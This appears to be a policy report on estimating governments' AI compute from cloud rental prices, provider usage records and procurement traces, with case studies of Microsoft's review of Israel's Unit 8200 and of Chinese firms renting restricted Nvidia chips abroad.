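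Long contracts also cost less per hour. Converge Digest reports that Sharon AI, a provider building in Australia, agreed to supply 8,000 B300s for five years for $1.25 billion. That works out to $3.57 per chip-hour. Another five-year Sharon AI contract, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, is worth $373 million and starts with 2,048 B300s. That would be $4.16 per chip-hour, or less if the customer takes more chips later.

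| Price per chip-hour | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |
| Nebius, on demand from 1 October 2026 | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
| Datasection, three years, signed 2025 | – | – | $3.06 | $3.39 after the switch, without set-up fee |
| Sharon AI, five years | – | – | – | $3.57 to $4.16 |

The prices in the top and bottom rows differ partly because the contracts vary in length and partly because the cheaper ones predate at least some of the year's price rises. Using the November price for Tencent's contracts would give 127 million chip-hours instead of 394 million. An analyst should therefore look for a price that matches the chip, signing date, length of commitment and kind of provider.

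The type of provider matters especially for governments, which buy heavily from the largest cloud companies. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged about $6.88 to $14.24 per chip-hour on demand in September 2026, while smaller specialists offered H100s from $1.99. Large government customers presumably negotiate discounts, but outsiders seldom learn how big the discounts are.

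Published rental price indexes help, though they measure different things. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual H100 deals in mid-October with advertised prices, whose median was $3.53. Indexes for the B200 have disagreed more. Tunguz cites one that rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, while World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* cites another that was already just under $5 at the start of the year.

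Using an average price across many chip models is even riskier. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median rental price of $5.45 for the newest group of chips in November 2026, but that group includes both the B200 and the RTX 5090, a card for gaming PCs. The mix of listings also changes from month to month.

For short rentals, the best starting point is probably a price index for a single GPU model. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes for the H100, A100 and B200 that combine prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. For longer commitments, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a survey of providers and buyers that separates prices by chip and by term, from on-demand to five years. SemiAnalysis has maintained the survey for paying clients, so a public body may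 need to pay for access.

### How far the estimate moves

Suppose an analyst knows that an agency spent $100 million on renting B200s, and nothing more. The training compute this could buy depends on price and utilisation:

| Price per chip-hour | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| $3 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
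| $6 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 |
| $9.50 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 |

Between $2 and $6 the highest figure is five times the lowest. With the late-2026 price included, it is eight times the lowest.

The fivefold range is a little too wide, because the price and the utilisation are unlikely to both be at their extremes. If errors in the two are unrelated, the analyst can combine them by taking the logarithm of each range (threefold for price, 1.67-fold for utilisation), adding the squares, taking the square root and exponentiating the result. This gives a range of about 3.4-fold. Most of it comes from the price, so an hour spent looking for the real price is more useful than an hour spent refining the utilisation.

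Not knowing the chip adds another uncertainty. This is what $100 million would have bought at EconoTimes' November prices, at 40 percent utilisation:

| Chip | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 33.9 million | 4.9 × 10^25 |
| H200 | 14.5 million | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| B200 | 10.5 million | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| B300 | 9.2 million | 3.0 × 10^25 |

The oldest chip gives the most FLOP per dollar. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but rented for more than twice as much, presumably because it has more and faster memory, which matters for running large models.

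### Contracts that convert badly or not at all

A contract's ceiling is a poor starting point for estimating compute because it can far exceed what the government buys. The Pentagon's shared cloud contract has a ceiling of $9 billion, which at $3 per chip-hour would pay for about 62,000 AI chips running continuously for five and a half years. Nothing in the public record suggests that military offices have rented anything close to that. Companies' announcements can also give only a maximum value. Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026) reports a contract worth "up to" $2.2 billion, under which the supplier will also buy, test and install the servers.

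Storage, networks and labour also inflate the estimate, though less obviously. Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026) describes another of Hec Tech's contracts, whose monthly fee includes five years of operation and maintenance. Any rental price includes some of that work, but not custom engineering. In Sydney, counting the set-up fee as rent would raise the apparent price by 8 percent. On a government contract with a team of consultants, the error could be far larger, and an analyst who cannot separate out the consultants' fees does not know how much was spent on AI chips.

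Even a bill in hours can be misleading if it doesn't specify the hardware. Nebius charges 1.5 cents an hour for a virtual share of an ordinary processor, so a million hours could cost $15,000 if they were for those shares or $8.5 million if they were for B200 chips.

Customers normally spend cloud credits at the provider's own rates, so the analyst should price credits differently from cash, using those rates instead of the lower price of a long contract. Google's $40 million gift to the Genesis Mission, for example, would buy 2.8 to 5.8 million chip-hours at the large clouds' September rates. Part of the gift was AI tokens, so 5.8 million is an upper limit.

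An analyst can't convert spending on software priced per user into compute, because the fee doesn't depend on use. Spending on software priced per token is slightly easier to convert. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that it uses, so a trillion tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. This calculation works for open models, whose size is public. Leading companies generally keep the size of their best models secret, and they charge different prices for tokens a model reads and tokens it writes, so an outsider who has only the bill can't do the calculation.

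Finally, reserved chips can stand idle. Utilisation in the formula describes chips that are running a job, so the analyst also has to allow for idle hours. If an agency used 70 percent of its reserved hours at 40 percent utilisation, it got 28 percent of the cluster's peak.

### When spending and compute move in opposite directions

Suppose an agency spends $10 million renting H100s at $2 an hour, and a year later spends $12 million at $2.95 an hour. Its spending rises 20 percent, but its chip-hours fall from 5 million to 4.1 million. Those prices are close to the actual ones for January and November 2026. World Journal points out that customers with older fixed-price contracts were paying less than the market rate by August, and that providers could raise prices on renewal without supplying more compute. A jump in a government's cloud spending in 2027 might come entirely from such price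 increases.

Earlier, the hourly price of an H100 had fallen from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis data cited by IntuitionLabs. An agency that cut its spending from $10 million to $5 million over that period could still have increased its chip-hours from 1.5 million to nearly 1.8 million.

Even when prices are steady, a government's spending in a given year may not reflect how much compute it uses that year, because it may pay before using the compute. Oracle will receive 30 percent of Tencent's $7 billion in advance. If a government paid the same amount that way, its first-year spending would include $2.1 billion for compute that it would mostly use later.

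Chip-hours are an imperfect measure of compute too. An agency that replaces 4 million H100 hours with 2 million B200 hours has halved its chip-hours but increased the peak FLOP available to it by about an eighth. Analysts tracking compute over several years should therefore report FLOP or name the chip, and should convert each year's spending at the price the agency paid that year.

### Ranges, limits and blanks

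| What the records show | What an analyst can report |
|---|---|
| Chip model, number of chips and term | Capacity and available chip-hours; a range for FLOP |
| Payments for AI chips, with the approximate date and type of contract | A range for chip-hours, and a wider one for FLOP |
| Payments for a mixture of cloud services | An upper limit |
| Credits | An upper limit, at the provider's own rates |
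| Tokens from a model of known size | A rough range for FLOP |
| A ceiling, or fees per user | No estimate |

Contract values can give a useful upper limit on compute. If an agency has paid a provider $3 million in total and no suitable chip rented for less than $2 an hour, it cannot have bought more than 1.5 million chip-hours from that provider. Even on B200s at 50 percent utilisation, that is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agency did not train a 10^26 FLOP model with that money. The lower limit is usually zero, because the agency might have spent all the money on something other than chips.

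A chip count can be converted into an amount of compute even when the price per hour is unknown. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* puts the total value of the two companies' agreements with Nscale, a British provider, at around $3 billion, and Tencent's share of the chips at about 6,000 GB300s. The report doesn't state how long the agreements last or how the money is divided between the customers, so a price per hour can't be calculated. But Tencent's chip count alone gives a planned capacity of around 360 million TPP.

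Adding up many contracts narrows the range only partly, because random errors in the separate estimates largely cancel but an error in an index price used for all of them does not. If the assumed price is two-thirds of the true price, the total number of chip-hours will be 50 percent too high. It is safer to calculate the total at both a low and a high price, and to list beside the results the value of the contracts that no one could convert into chip-hours.

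## Getting usage records from the cloud provider

An estimate based on a contract's value depends heavily on the price the analyst assumes. The provider's usage records make that assumption unnecessary because they list the machines and hours used. They also cover donated compute, since a provider has to meter credits to know when they run out. But an auditor still has to obtain the records and decide how far to trust them.

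### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six companies to learn what providers record about their customers.

| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
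| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | At some providers | Partly, in the same way |
| The job itself | Code, data, settings | Normally not | Does not apply |

Billing records are the most useful records for counting compute and the hardest to fake, because a customer can't use a machine without requesting it. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and know which data centre the customer is using.

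Cloud providers normally don't look at a customer's code or data. Their terms generally let them do so only with the customer's permission, to keep the service running, or when legally compelled. An auditor could therefore learn from the provider that an agency ran 4,000 chips for a month, but not whether the agency was modelling the weather or analysing phone calls.

Heim and colleagues argue that governments could use providers as both record keepers and verifiers. A record keeper stores information and hands it over when the law requires. A verifier checks what a customer has claimed, for instance that it used a cluster for several small training runs rather than one large one. Record keeping needs little new technology, but verification is harder.

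A provider can estimate a customer's FLOP from the number of chips rented, the hours and an assumed utilisation, or from hardware measurements, such as readings from counters inside the chips that track how many instructions the chips carry out. The estimate based on the rental is an upper limit for any single job. The paper estimates that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. That seems too high, since the usual formula gives about 38,000.

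An auditor should ask for both an account's total hours and the largest number of chips it used at one time. A customer who splits a training run between several providers may stay below a limit on total FLOP at each one, but the size of each cluster would still look suspicious.

### Telling training from other uses

Some rules might apply only to training, so a tracker may need to know whether the chips were training a model. A large training run is fairly distinctive. It uses thousands of chips on a fast network, keeps them steadily busy, moves data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little with the internet. A public chatbot would probably have much more outside traffic, with busy and quiet hours.

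Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, software used records of more than 3,000 jobs on a university system to tell ten AI model designs apart with 95 percent accuracy. Classifiers for other kinds of high-performance computing have done about as well, some using only power consumption.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few types of machine, and real customers are more varied. Even 95 percent accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are training runs that the customer should have reported, and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It will catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980, so most of its alarms will be false.

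The 2024 paper therefore proposes combining the software with other checks. The provider would look only at customers whose machines could handle a very large training run. It would ask them to declare what they were doing, compare the declaration with the pattern of activity and investigate doubtful cases by hand.

A customer can also disguise a job, for example by using unusual number formats or leaving chips partly idle. This wastes computing time, which might deter a company from disguising a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. It seems less likely to deter a government that cares more about secrecy than cost.

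Some newer chips, including the H100, have a protected area that could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, developers had not fully tested this in commercial use. When an auditor works for the same government as the agency, it is easier to make the agency label and log its own jobs.

### How an agency can keep its own count

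The agency should first find out who controls its cloud accounts. Providers typically let a large customer group its accounts under a master account, whose owner can see the usage of all the others. If a reseller owns the master account, the agency may see only what the reseller passes on. A department can also have several master accounts without knowing it, because its offices may buy cloud services separately. GAO found that 15 of the 24 agencies it studied had a central office primarily responsible for buying cloud services. At the Defense Department, each military service has its own cloud office. An auditor there would need a full list of accounts before adding up usage, and could check the list against payments to cloud companies.

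Next, staff should tag every machine they start with the name of a project. Without tags, the records show how much an agency used but not which project used it. The US Office of Personnel Management adopted a tagging policy during a trial of cloud cost management. Untagged use also makes project totals less precise. If 30 percent of chip-hours have no tag, a project that appears to have used 100,000 chip-hours could have used many more.

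The agency should then export its usage every month and convert it to a common format. Interior Department officials told GAO that each provider's cost data were different, so the agency can't add up files from two providers without converting them first. A workable format would have columns for the account, project, chip model, number of chips, hours, region, price and any credits. The number of chips matters because some bills count machines instead. Keeping the provider's original files lets an auditor check the conversion.

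Agencies that buy through a reseller should require the same detail from it, preferably in the form of the cloud provider's own export. The Treasury, for example, uses a single outside vendor to reach several cloud providers. With such an arrangement, one invoice without that detail could hide an agency's use of all of them.

Contracts can make usage records easier to obtain. GAO found that eight agencies had standard clauses establishing that the agency owns the metadata its contractors use. OPM's clause entitles the agency to retrieve its information, including metadata, from a cloud provider. The National Science Foundation's model clauses give officials access to a contractor's facilities, records and databases for monitoring.

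The agencies seem to have written most of these clauses to protect their data, not to measure computing use. Metadata about an agency's files may not include the provider's log of machine hours. A clause for tracking compute should name the usage logs, state how long the provider must keep them, and bind resellers and subcontractors too. It should stay in force after the contract ends, since audits often start years later.

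Pricing terms can also help. Federal guidance from October 2025 describes contracts under which the agency pays a fixed price for each unit it uses. If the unit is an hour on a named chip, every invoice contains a count of chip-hours.

Finally, the agency should reconcile its records. Here is an invented example for one month, at a contract price of $3 per chip-hour:

| Record | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
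| Agency's own log of jobs | 62,000 |
| Provider's usage export | 70,000 |
| Reseller's invoice of $231,000, divided by $3 | 77,000 |

The gap of 8,000 chip-hours between the agency's figure and the provider's might have an innocent cause, since four eight-chip machines left running idle for 250 hours would account for all of it. The other gap, of $21,000, could be the reseller's fee, a storage charge or another customer's usage on the wrong bill. The auditor should ask about each gap separately, because the first affects the amount of useful computing and the second may affect only the cost.

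The agency's own log is important because outsiders can't inspect how the provider allocates, measures and bills for usage. According to Heim and colleagues, no major provider publishes exactly how it does this.

### The dispute over FinOps

Most of this procedure is already part of FinOps (short for "financial operations"), in which finance and technical staff manage cloud costs together using the same usage data. FinOps could help many agencies, since officials at 17 of the 24 told GAO that they had trouble managing or reporting cloud costs. In 2023, GSA published a FinOps guide that recommends monthly reports, and it then ran trials with seven agencies.

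One Army division said it had avoided $15.3 million in costs and saved another $11.3 million, and OPM said it was saving more than $500,000 a year, mainly on storage. GSA estimated that wider use of FinOps and of providers' discount plans could save $2.35 billion over five years, out of about $7 billion that agencies were expected to spend on cloud infrastructure from 2023 to 2028. These are the agencies' own figures, and savings from discounts would not change how much computing the agencies use.

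The $7 billion also gives some idea of how much federal cloud spending FinOps reports might cover. It averages $1.4 billion a year, at most about a seventh of the total. GSA's guide covers only infrastructure, so it may leave out most of the spending, but infrastructure is the part that matters most for counting chip-hours.

In June 2026 GAO recommended that GSA require agencies to use FinOps and report the benefits. GSA refused. Its administrator said the agency had no authority to require this, and that FinOps was a framework agencies could adopt, not a problem with purchasing. GAO kept the recommendation and replied that GSA did have the authority. The executive order of March 2025 had put GSA's administrator in charge of all government-wide technology contracts, and a White House budget office memorandum had made GSA responsible for reducing inefficient purchasing under those contracts.

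GSA's position is defensible, because power over how the government buys cloud services doesn't obviously include power over how each agency manages them afterwards. But GSA could get much of the same information through a narrower measure, such as requiring every seller on its own contracts to supply usage data in a standard format. The White House budget office could probably settle the matter with an instruction to agencies. Its procurement staff supported the idea but did not tell GAO of any plans to require it.

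The recommendation would produce reports on money saved, not on chip-hours. But agencies need detailed usage data to run FinOps, and counting chip-hours from that data takes little extra work. Nine agencies consider their own spending data better than the central contract database, so outsiders filing freedom-of-information requests should ask for those internal records. A request for "monthly cloud cost and usage reports" is more likely to succeed than one for "all records about compute".

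### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military unit

A 2025 dispute involving Israel's Ministry of Defense, which used Microsoft's Azure cloud, tested how much a provider can learn about a government customer without reading its files.

In early 2025, the Associated Press reported that internal Microsoft data connected several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft reviewed the matter with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms of service or used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

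On August 6 the Guardian published a more specific allegation, that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, the system had reportedly been storing calls since 2022 in a separate area of Azure set up for the unit. Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear whether all of the data belonged to the unit.

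Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out a second review, with technical help from a consultancy. The investigators examined Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files.

On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services.

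Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* gives the final results. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported them in the Guardian in June 2026, in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. The factual findings had not changed. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use was permitted, and was tightening its checks before signing national security contracts. It was also reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.

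Business records were therefore enough to confirm the customer, the types of service and a location. They did not show what the stored files contained, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes that nobody examined the contents. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft's public statements also give no amounts, either of storage in terabytes or of AI service in chip-hours, though the company presumably knew how much of each it had billed for. Someone tracking the ministry's compute could record that it used Microsoft's AI services in 2025, but not how much it used.

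The two reviews reached different conclusions about the same customer within about four months. One possible reason is that the first relied partly on what employees said. After the Guardian's report, senior executives worried that some staff in Israel might have concealed what they knew, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*. The second review also had a more precise allegation to check, which named a unit and a type of data. Yet if the Associated Press was right, Microsoft's own data had connected subscriptions to the unit before the first review ended. An auditor in a similar position should check the list of accounts and their usage by region before interviewing people.

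Cutting off the services may not have reduced the unit's computing for long. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Anyone who relied on Microsoft's records alone would have seen the unit's usage fall, even if the computing had continued elsewhere.

### Use that the provider can't or won't report

The Israeli case was easier than many others would be, because Microsoft described most of its dealings with the ministry as a standard commercial relationship. But Microsoft could not see how the ministry used software on its own servers, or what it did in a government cloud that other companies supplied. Microsoft had also provided limited emergency support outside its usual agreements in the weeks after October 7, 2023, to help rescue hostages. An auditor should ask about such special access separately, since it may not appear in ordinary billing records.

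Usage is even harder to track when the work is classified. A provider may run this work in a separate set of data centres, called a classified region, with no connection to its public cloud. The detailed logs may never leave that region, so the company's ordinary billing staff may see only a total. Employees with clearance might have access to more but be forbidden to discuss it, even with headquarters. Microsoft didn't say whether this had been a problem in Israel, but its decision to review security clearances suggests that it could be. Only an auditor with clearance and a legal right to the logs is likely to get a reliable count.

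A government can also negotiate terms that limit which usage records a provider keeps, who may see them and whom the provider may tell about them. The terms may be confidential too, so a provider's refusal to say whether a ministry is a customer is not evidence that it isn't.

Providers have a financial reason to avoid learning too much about a large customer. Heim and colleagues discuss a similar problem in which a provider and an AI developer with close business ties would both gain from false reports. They suggest protecting whistleblowers and having regulators inspect some companies directly. A large government contract could create a similar incentive, and the government might be both customer and regulator.

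Microsoft's decision to disable services for a defence ministry shows that providers don't always give in to this temptation. But the company acted after press reports and employee complaints, and it chose the law firm that investigated. Other providers have disclosed less. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about their human rights commitments. It says neither gave a substantive answer and Amazon didn't acknowledge the request. So outsiders can't rely on voluntary reviews for regular information about government compute.

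### Publishing totals instead of logs

Providers and their customers have good reasons to keep detailed logs private. Internet addresses and login times can identify individual employees. A sudden increase in a defence agency's usage could reveal that it was preparing an operation. The logs might also help a competitor estimate the provider's spare capacity or discounts. Foreign customers also worry that a provider will pass their data to its own government. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

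Most of these objections apply much less to totals. An agency could publish the chip-hours it used each quarter, by type of chip, without revealing any employee, job or price. European privacy law protects people far more strictly than organisations, so it should rarely prevent this. Heim and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, in which governments receive aggregate, anonymous statistics and providers keep the details confidential unless the law or an investigation requires disclosure.

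Totals can still reveal an agency's secret usage if they cover too few customers. Suppose three agencies rent large clusters in one region, and the provider publishes a combined figure of 9 million chip-hours. If two of the agencies have already reported using 2 million and 3 million, anyone can work out that the third used 4 million. To reduce this risk, the provider could combine regions, delay publication by a year or give only a range. Each change would make the figure less useful to a legislature, so a committee with the right clearances might receive the exact figures while the public gets the range.

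A single forbidden project is also easy to miss in aggregate reports. If an agency normally uses 20 million chip-hours a quarter, an unauthorised training run of 500,000 chip-hours would raise the total by 2.5 percent, well within ordinary variation. To find it, an auditor would need the logs for individual projects, or at least a random sample of them. The auditor could also use those logs to check the published total.

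## Tracing compute rented through intermediaries and abroad

A cloud provider's log identifies the account holder, which may be a reseller or a foreign company renting for somebody else. In those cases, the log can record the chip-hours accurately without identifying the real user. An investigator then has to look for the user in other records, such as tenders, providers' notices to shareholders, company registers and customs data.

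The best-documented cases are Chinese, because US export controls gave journalists and officials a reason to find out who was using restricted Nvidia chips. Renting those chips abroad was generally legal under US law until the US tightened its rules in November 2026. Three of the four main cases concern private companies, so they are better evidence of how tracing works than of how much compute the Chinese government has.

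Users of rented compute fall into three groups: state bodies, such as ministries and army units; state-linked organisations, such as public universities and state-owned manufacturers, which depend on the state but also do their own work; and private companies, such as Tencent and Alibaba. Chips rented by private companies count as government compute only if a public body uses them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba are both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but the listing is a US judgement about their ties and does not show who uses their machines.

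### Tenders by eleven state-linked entities

In August 2024, Reuters listed 11 state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted US technology through cloud services. Its reporters had reviewed more than 50 tender documents from the previous year, all on public Chinese databases, according to the investigation, which VOA carried as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. Six of the 11 were universities or colleges, three were research institutes and two were companies, with no ministries or military units among them.

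These are some of the more detailed entries:

| Buyer | What it sought | Intermediary | Left unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Amazon account with access to A100 and H100 chips, 200,000 yuan ($28,000) | Yunda Technology | Purpose, hours used |
| University of Science and Technology of China, Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management | Cloud provider, purpose |
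| Southern University of Science and Technology | Four months on one server with eight A100s, 196,000 yuan | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology | Purpose |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens from OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | Amount of chip time |
| Zhejiang Lab | Amazon cloud services, 184,000 yuan | – | Whether the purchase happened (the lab said it did not) |

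The Southern University entry is the easiest to convert. Four months on eight chips is about 23,000 chip-hours, at $1.17 each. Sichuan University was buying access to a good model, and its tokens required very little compute. Even if the model used a trillion parameters, they would take about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or some 56 chip-hours on H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

The Suzhou institute's request was far larger than the others. Its 4,000 chips would have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 20 million, above the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Hefei Advanced Computing Center won the tender a month later, but Reuters could not identify the cloud provider behind it, so an investigator has no obvious company to ask whether the machines were ever switched on.

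A tender shows what a buyer wanted, and the award notice, if there is one, names the supplier, but neither proves that the buyer got what it asked for. A vocational college in Fujian paid 85,000 yuan for an Amazon account that was supposed to provide access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. Amazon said that most of the money was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. The price supports Amazon's explanation, since at $1.17 per chip-hour the whole sum would have rented 4,000 chips for only two and a half hours.

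It is also unclear where the machines were. Tan describes the 11 entities as using clouds in third countries, but Reuters' list mentions an overseas account for only one of them, a chip-design centre that wanted to use Anthropic's Claude. Some of the other machines may have been in China, because Nvidia sold A100s there before the export ban.

Reuters also used Amazon's Chinese-language marketing posts. After the reporters contacted Amazon, the company added notes to dozens of the posts and removed several others, so saving copies before asking for comment is wise.

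Tenders can also reveal state bodies that are seeking compute. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found army units and defence universities seeking restricted Nvidia chips, often by name and through the military's official procurement channels. They were buying hardware rather than renting it, but an army that publishes tenders for chips might also publish some for cloud services.

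C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that the chips were often inside large orders for many products. A search for chip names in tender titles would miss many of these purchases, so an investigator has to read the item lists. The count of 56 includes only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and C4ADS considers it almost certainly too low.

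### How Tencent's name came out

Tenders usually name the user and may omit the provider. In the Tencent case, by contrast, the provider was known, but it did not name the user. Datasection, which is listed in Tokyo, named the intermediary, NowNaw Japan, through which it had "indirectly" signed the first contract, but described the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers, a description that fits perhaps a dozen companies.

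The customer's name comes from press reports. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, published by Stocktwits, says that a person who had learned of the connection through business in Japan told Barron's the customer was Tencent. The Financial Times also named Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter, in a passage that Wccftech reproduces. The two reports could share an anonymous source. The identification is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the number of chips.

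The intermediary also appears in Datasection's accounts. W.Media reports that it accounted for 30.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, essentially all of Datasection's revenue from AI infrastructure. The company's earlier notices about the extra order, which it filled with another firm's machines, imply a similar amount. One month at $25.8 million and five at about $33 million come to roughly $190 million, or 30 billion yen at 155 yen to the dollar. This suggests that the extra order produced almost all of that revenue, as one would expect if the Osaka and Sydney clusters were not yet running. But both figures come from Datasection, so they cannot confirm who used the compute.

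W.Media spells the intermediary's name "NauNau", while Datasection's English notices use "NowNaw". A search for one spelling will miss the other, so searching for the intermediary's Japanese name or company registration number is safer.

### INF Tech's chips in Indonesia

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a private Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, had access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The newspaper had traced the hardware from owner to owner. According to PC Gamer's summary, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. The Journal's sources linked Indosat's purchase to INF Tech's business.

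The chip count is easy to check, because a standard rack of this type holds 72 chips and 32 racks hold 2,304. But the chain of sales ends with Indosat, so the link to INF Tech depends on what people told the newspaper.

Second-hand accounts of the case disagree about where the chips are. PC Gamer says they reached China, but Tom's Hardware says a company in Jakarta operates them and that lawyers consider the arrangement legal. Tan also places them in an Indonesian data centre. The roughly 2,300 chips belong in a count of compute available to Chinese companies for as long as the contract lasts, but not in an inventory of chips located in China.

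Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The second claim seems overstated. At 40 percent utilisation, 2,304 chips with a B200's peak speed could do about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, or nearly two-thirds of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The chip count alone does not show whether INF Tech used the chips for close to a year.

PC Gamer also notes that Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent. That stake is a reason to examine the sale, but it is not evidence of who used the machines afterwards.

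### Alibaba, Apex and Megaspeed

Alibaba reportedly rented Nvidia chips from Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The two did not deal with each other directly, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Between them stood a Singapore company called Apex Enterprise Solutions. Reporters connected the three with public records:

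1. **Ownership.** Singapore's company register lists a Cayman Islands company as Apex's immediate parent and Alibaba Group Holding as its ultimate parent, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* reports.
2. **Payment.** Documents from the same register show a service agreement between Apex and Megaspeed dated January 8, 2024, and a prepayment from Apex of up to nearly $474 million on June 18, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, which carries Bloomberg's account.
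3. **Collateral.** Malaysian records show that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex, also on June 18. The pledge was still active in November 2026.
4. **Deliveries.** Customs records show 60 servers with H200 chips in Indonesia on June 12 and 30 with H800 chips entering Malaysia on June 21.

The registers show that an Alibaba company paid Megaspeed and held a claim on its equipment, but they do not give the purpose of the service agreement. Bloomberg relied for that on a person close to Alibaba, who described the agreement as a deal to rent computing power.

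Other details support the link without proving it. Apex's registered address is in a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease, and one of Apex's directors is also a director of Alibaba Cloud's Singapore company. The Straits Times found a former Apex director with the same name as an Alibaba Cloud executive, but could not confirm that they were the same person. A short-seller, Culper Research, had already drawn attention to the financing in May 2026. It stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, which was a good reason to check the registers instead of repeating its claims.

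Leaked papers later suggested much larger amounts. In December 2026 Reuters described 110 internal contract approvals from Megaspeed, worth $13.3 billion in total. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* summarises two entries that involve Apex: a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for another 440. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system. INF Tech's racks cost about $3.1 million each, so these systems may be similar racks. If they hold 72 chips each and the two entries don't overlap, Apex had arranged for about 76,000 chips. The papers do not identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies used the machines remotely.

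The published totals for this case measure different things, so adding them up would be a mistake. The $13.3 billion includes equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, so the same machines could appear in it several times. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites an unnamed person who put Apex's prepayments at about $4.2 billion, but some of that went to companies other than Megaspeed. Customs data show that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware, or around 136,000 units, by November 2025, according to Thairath Online.

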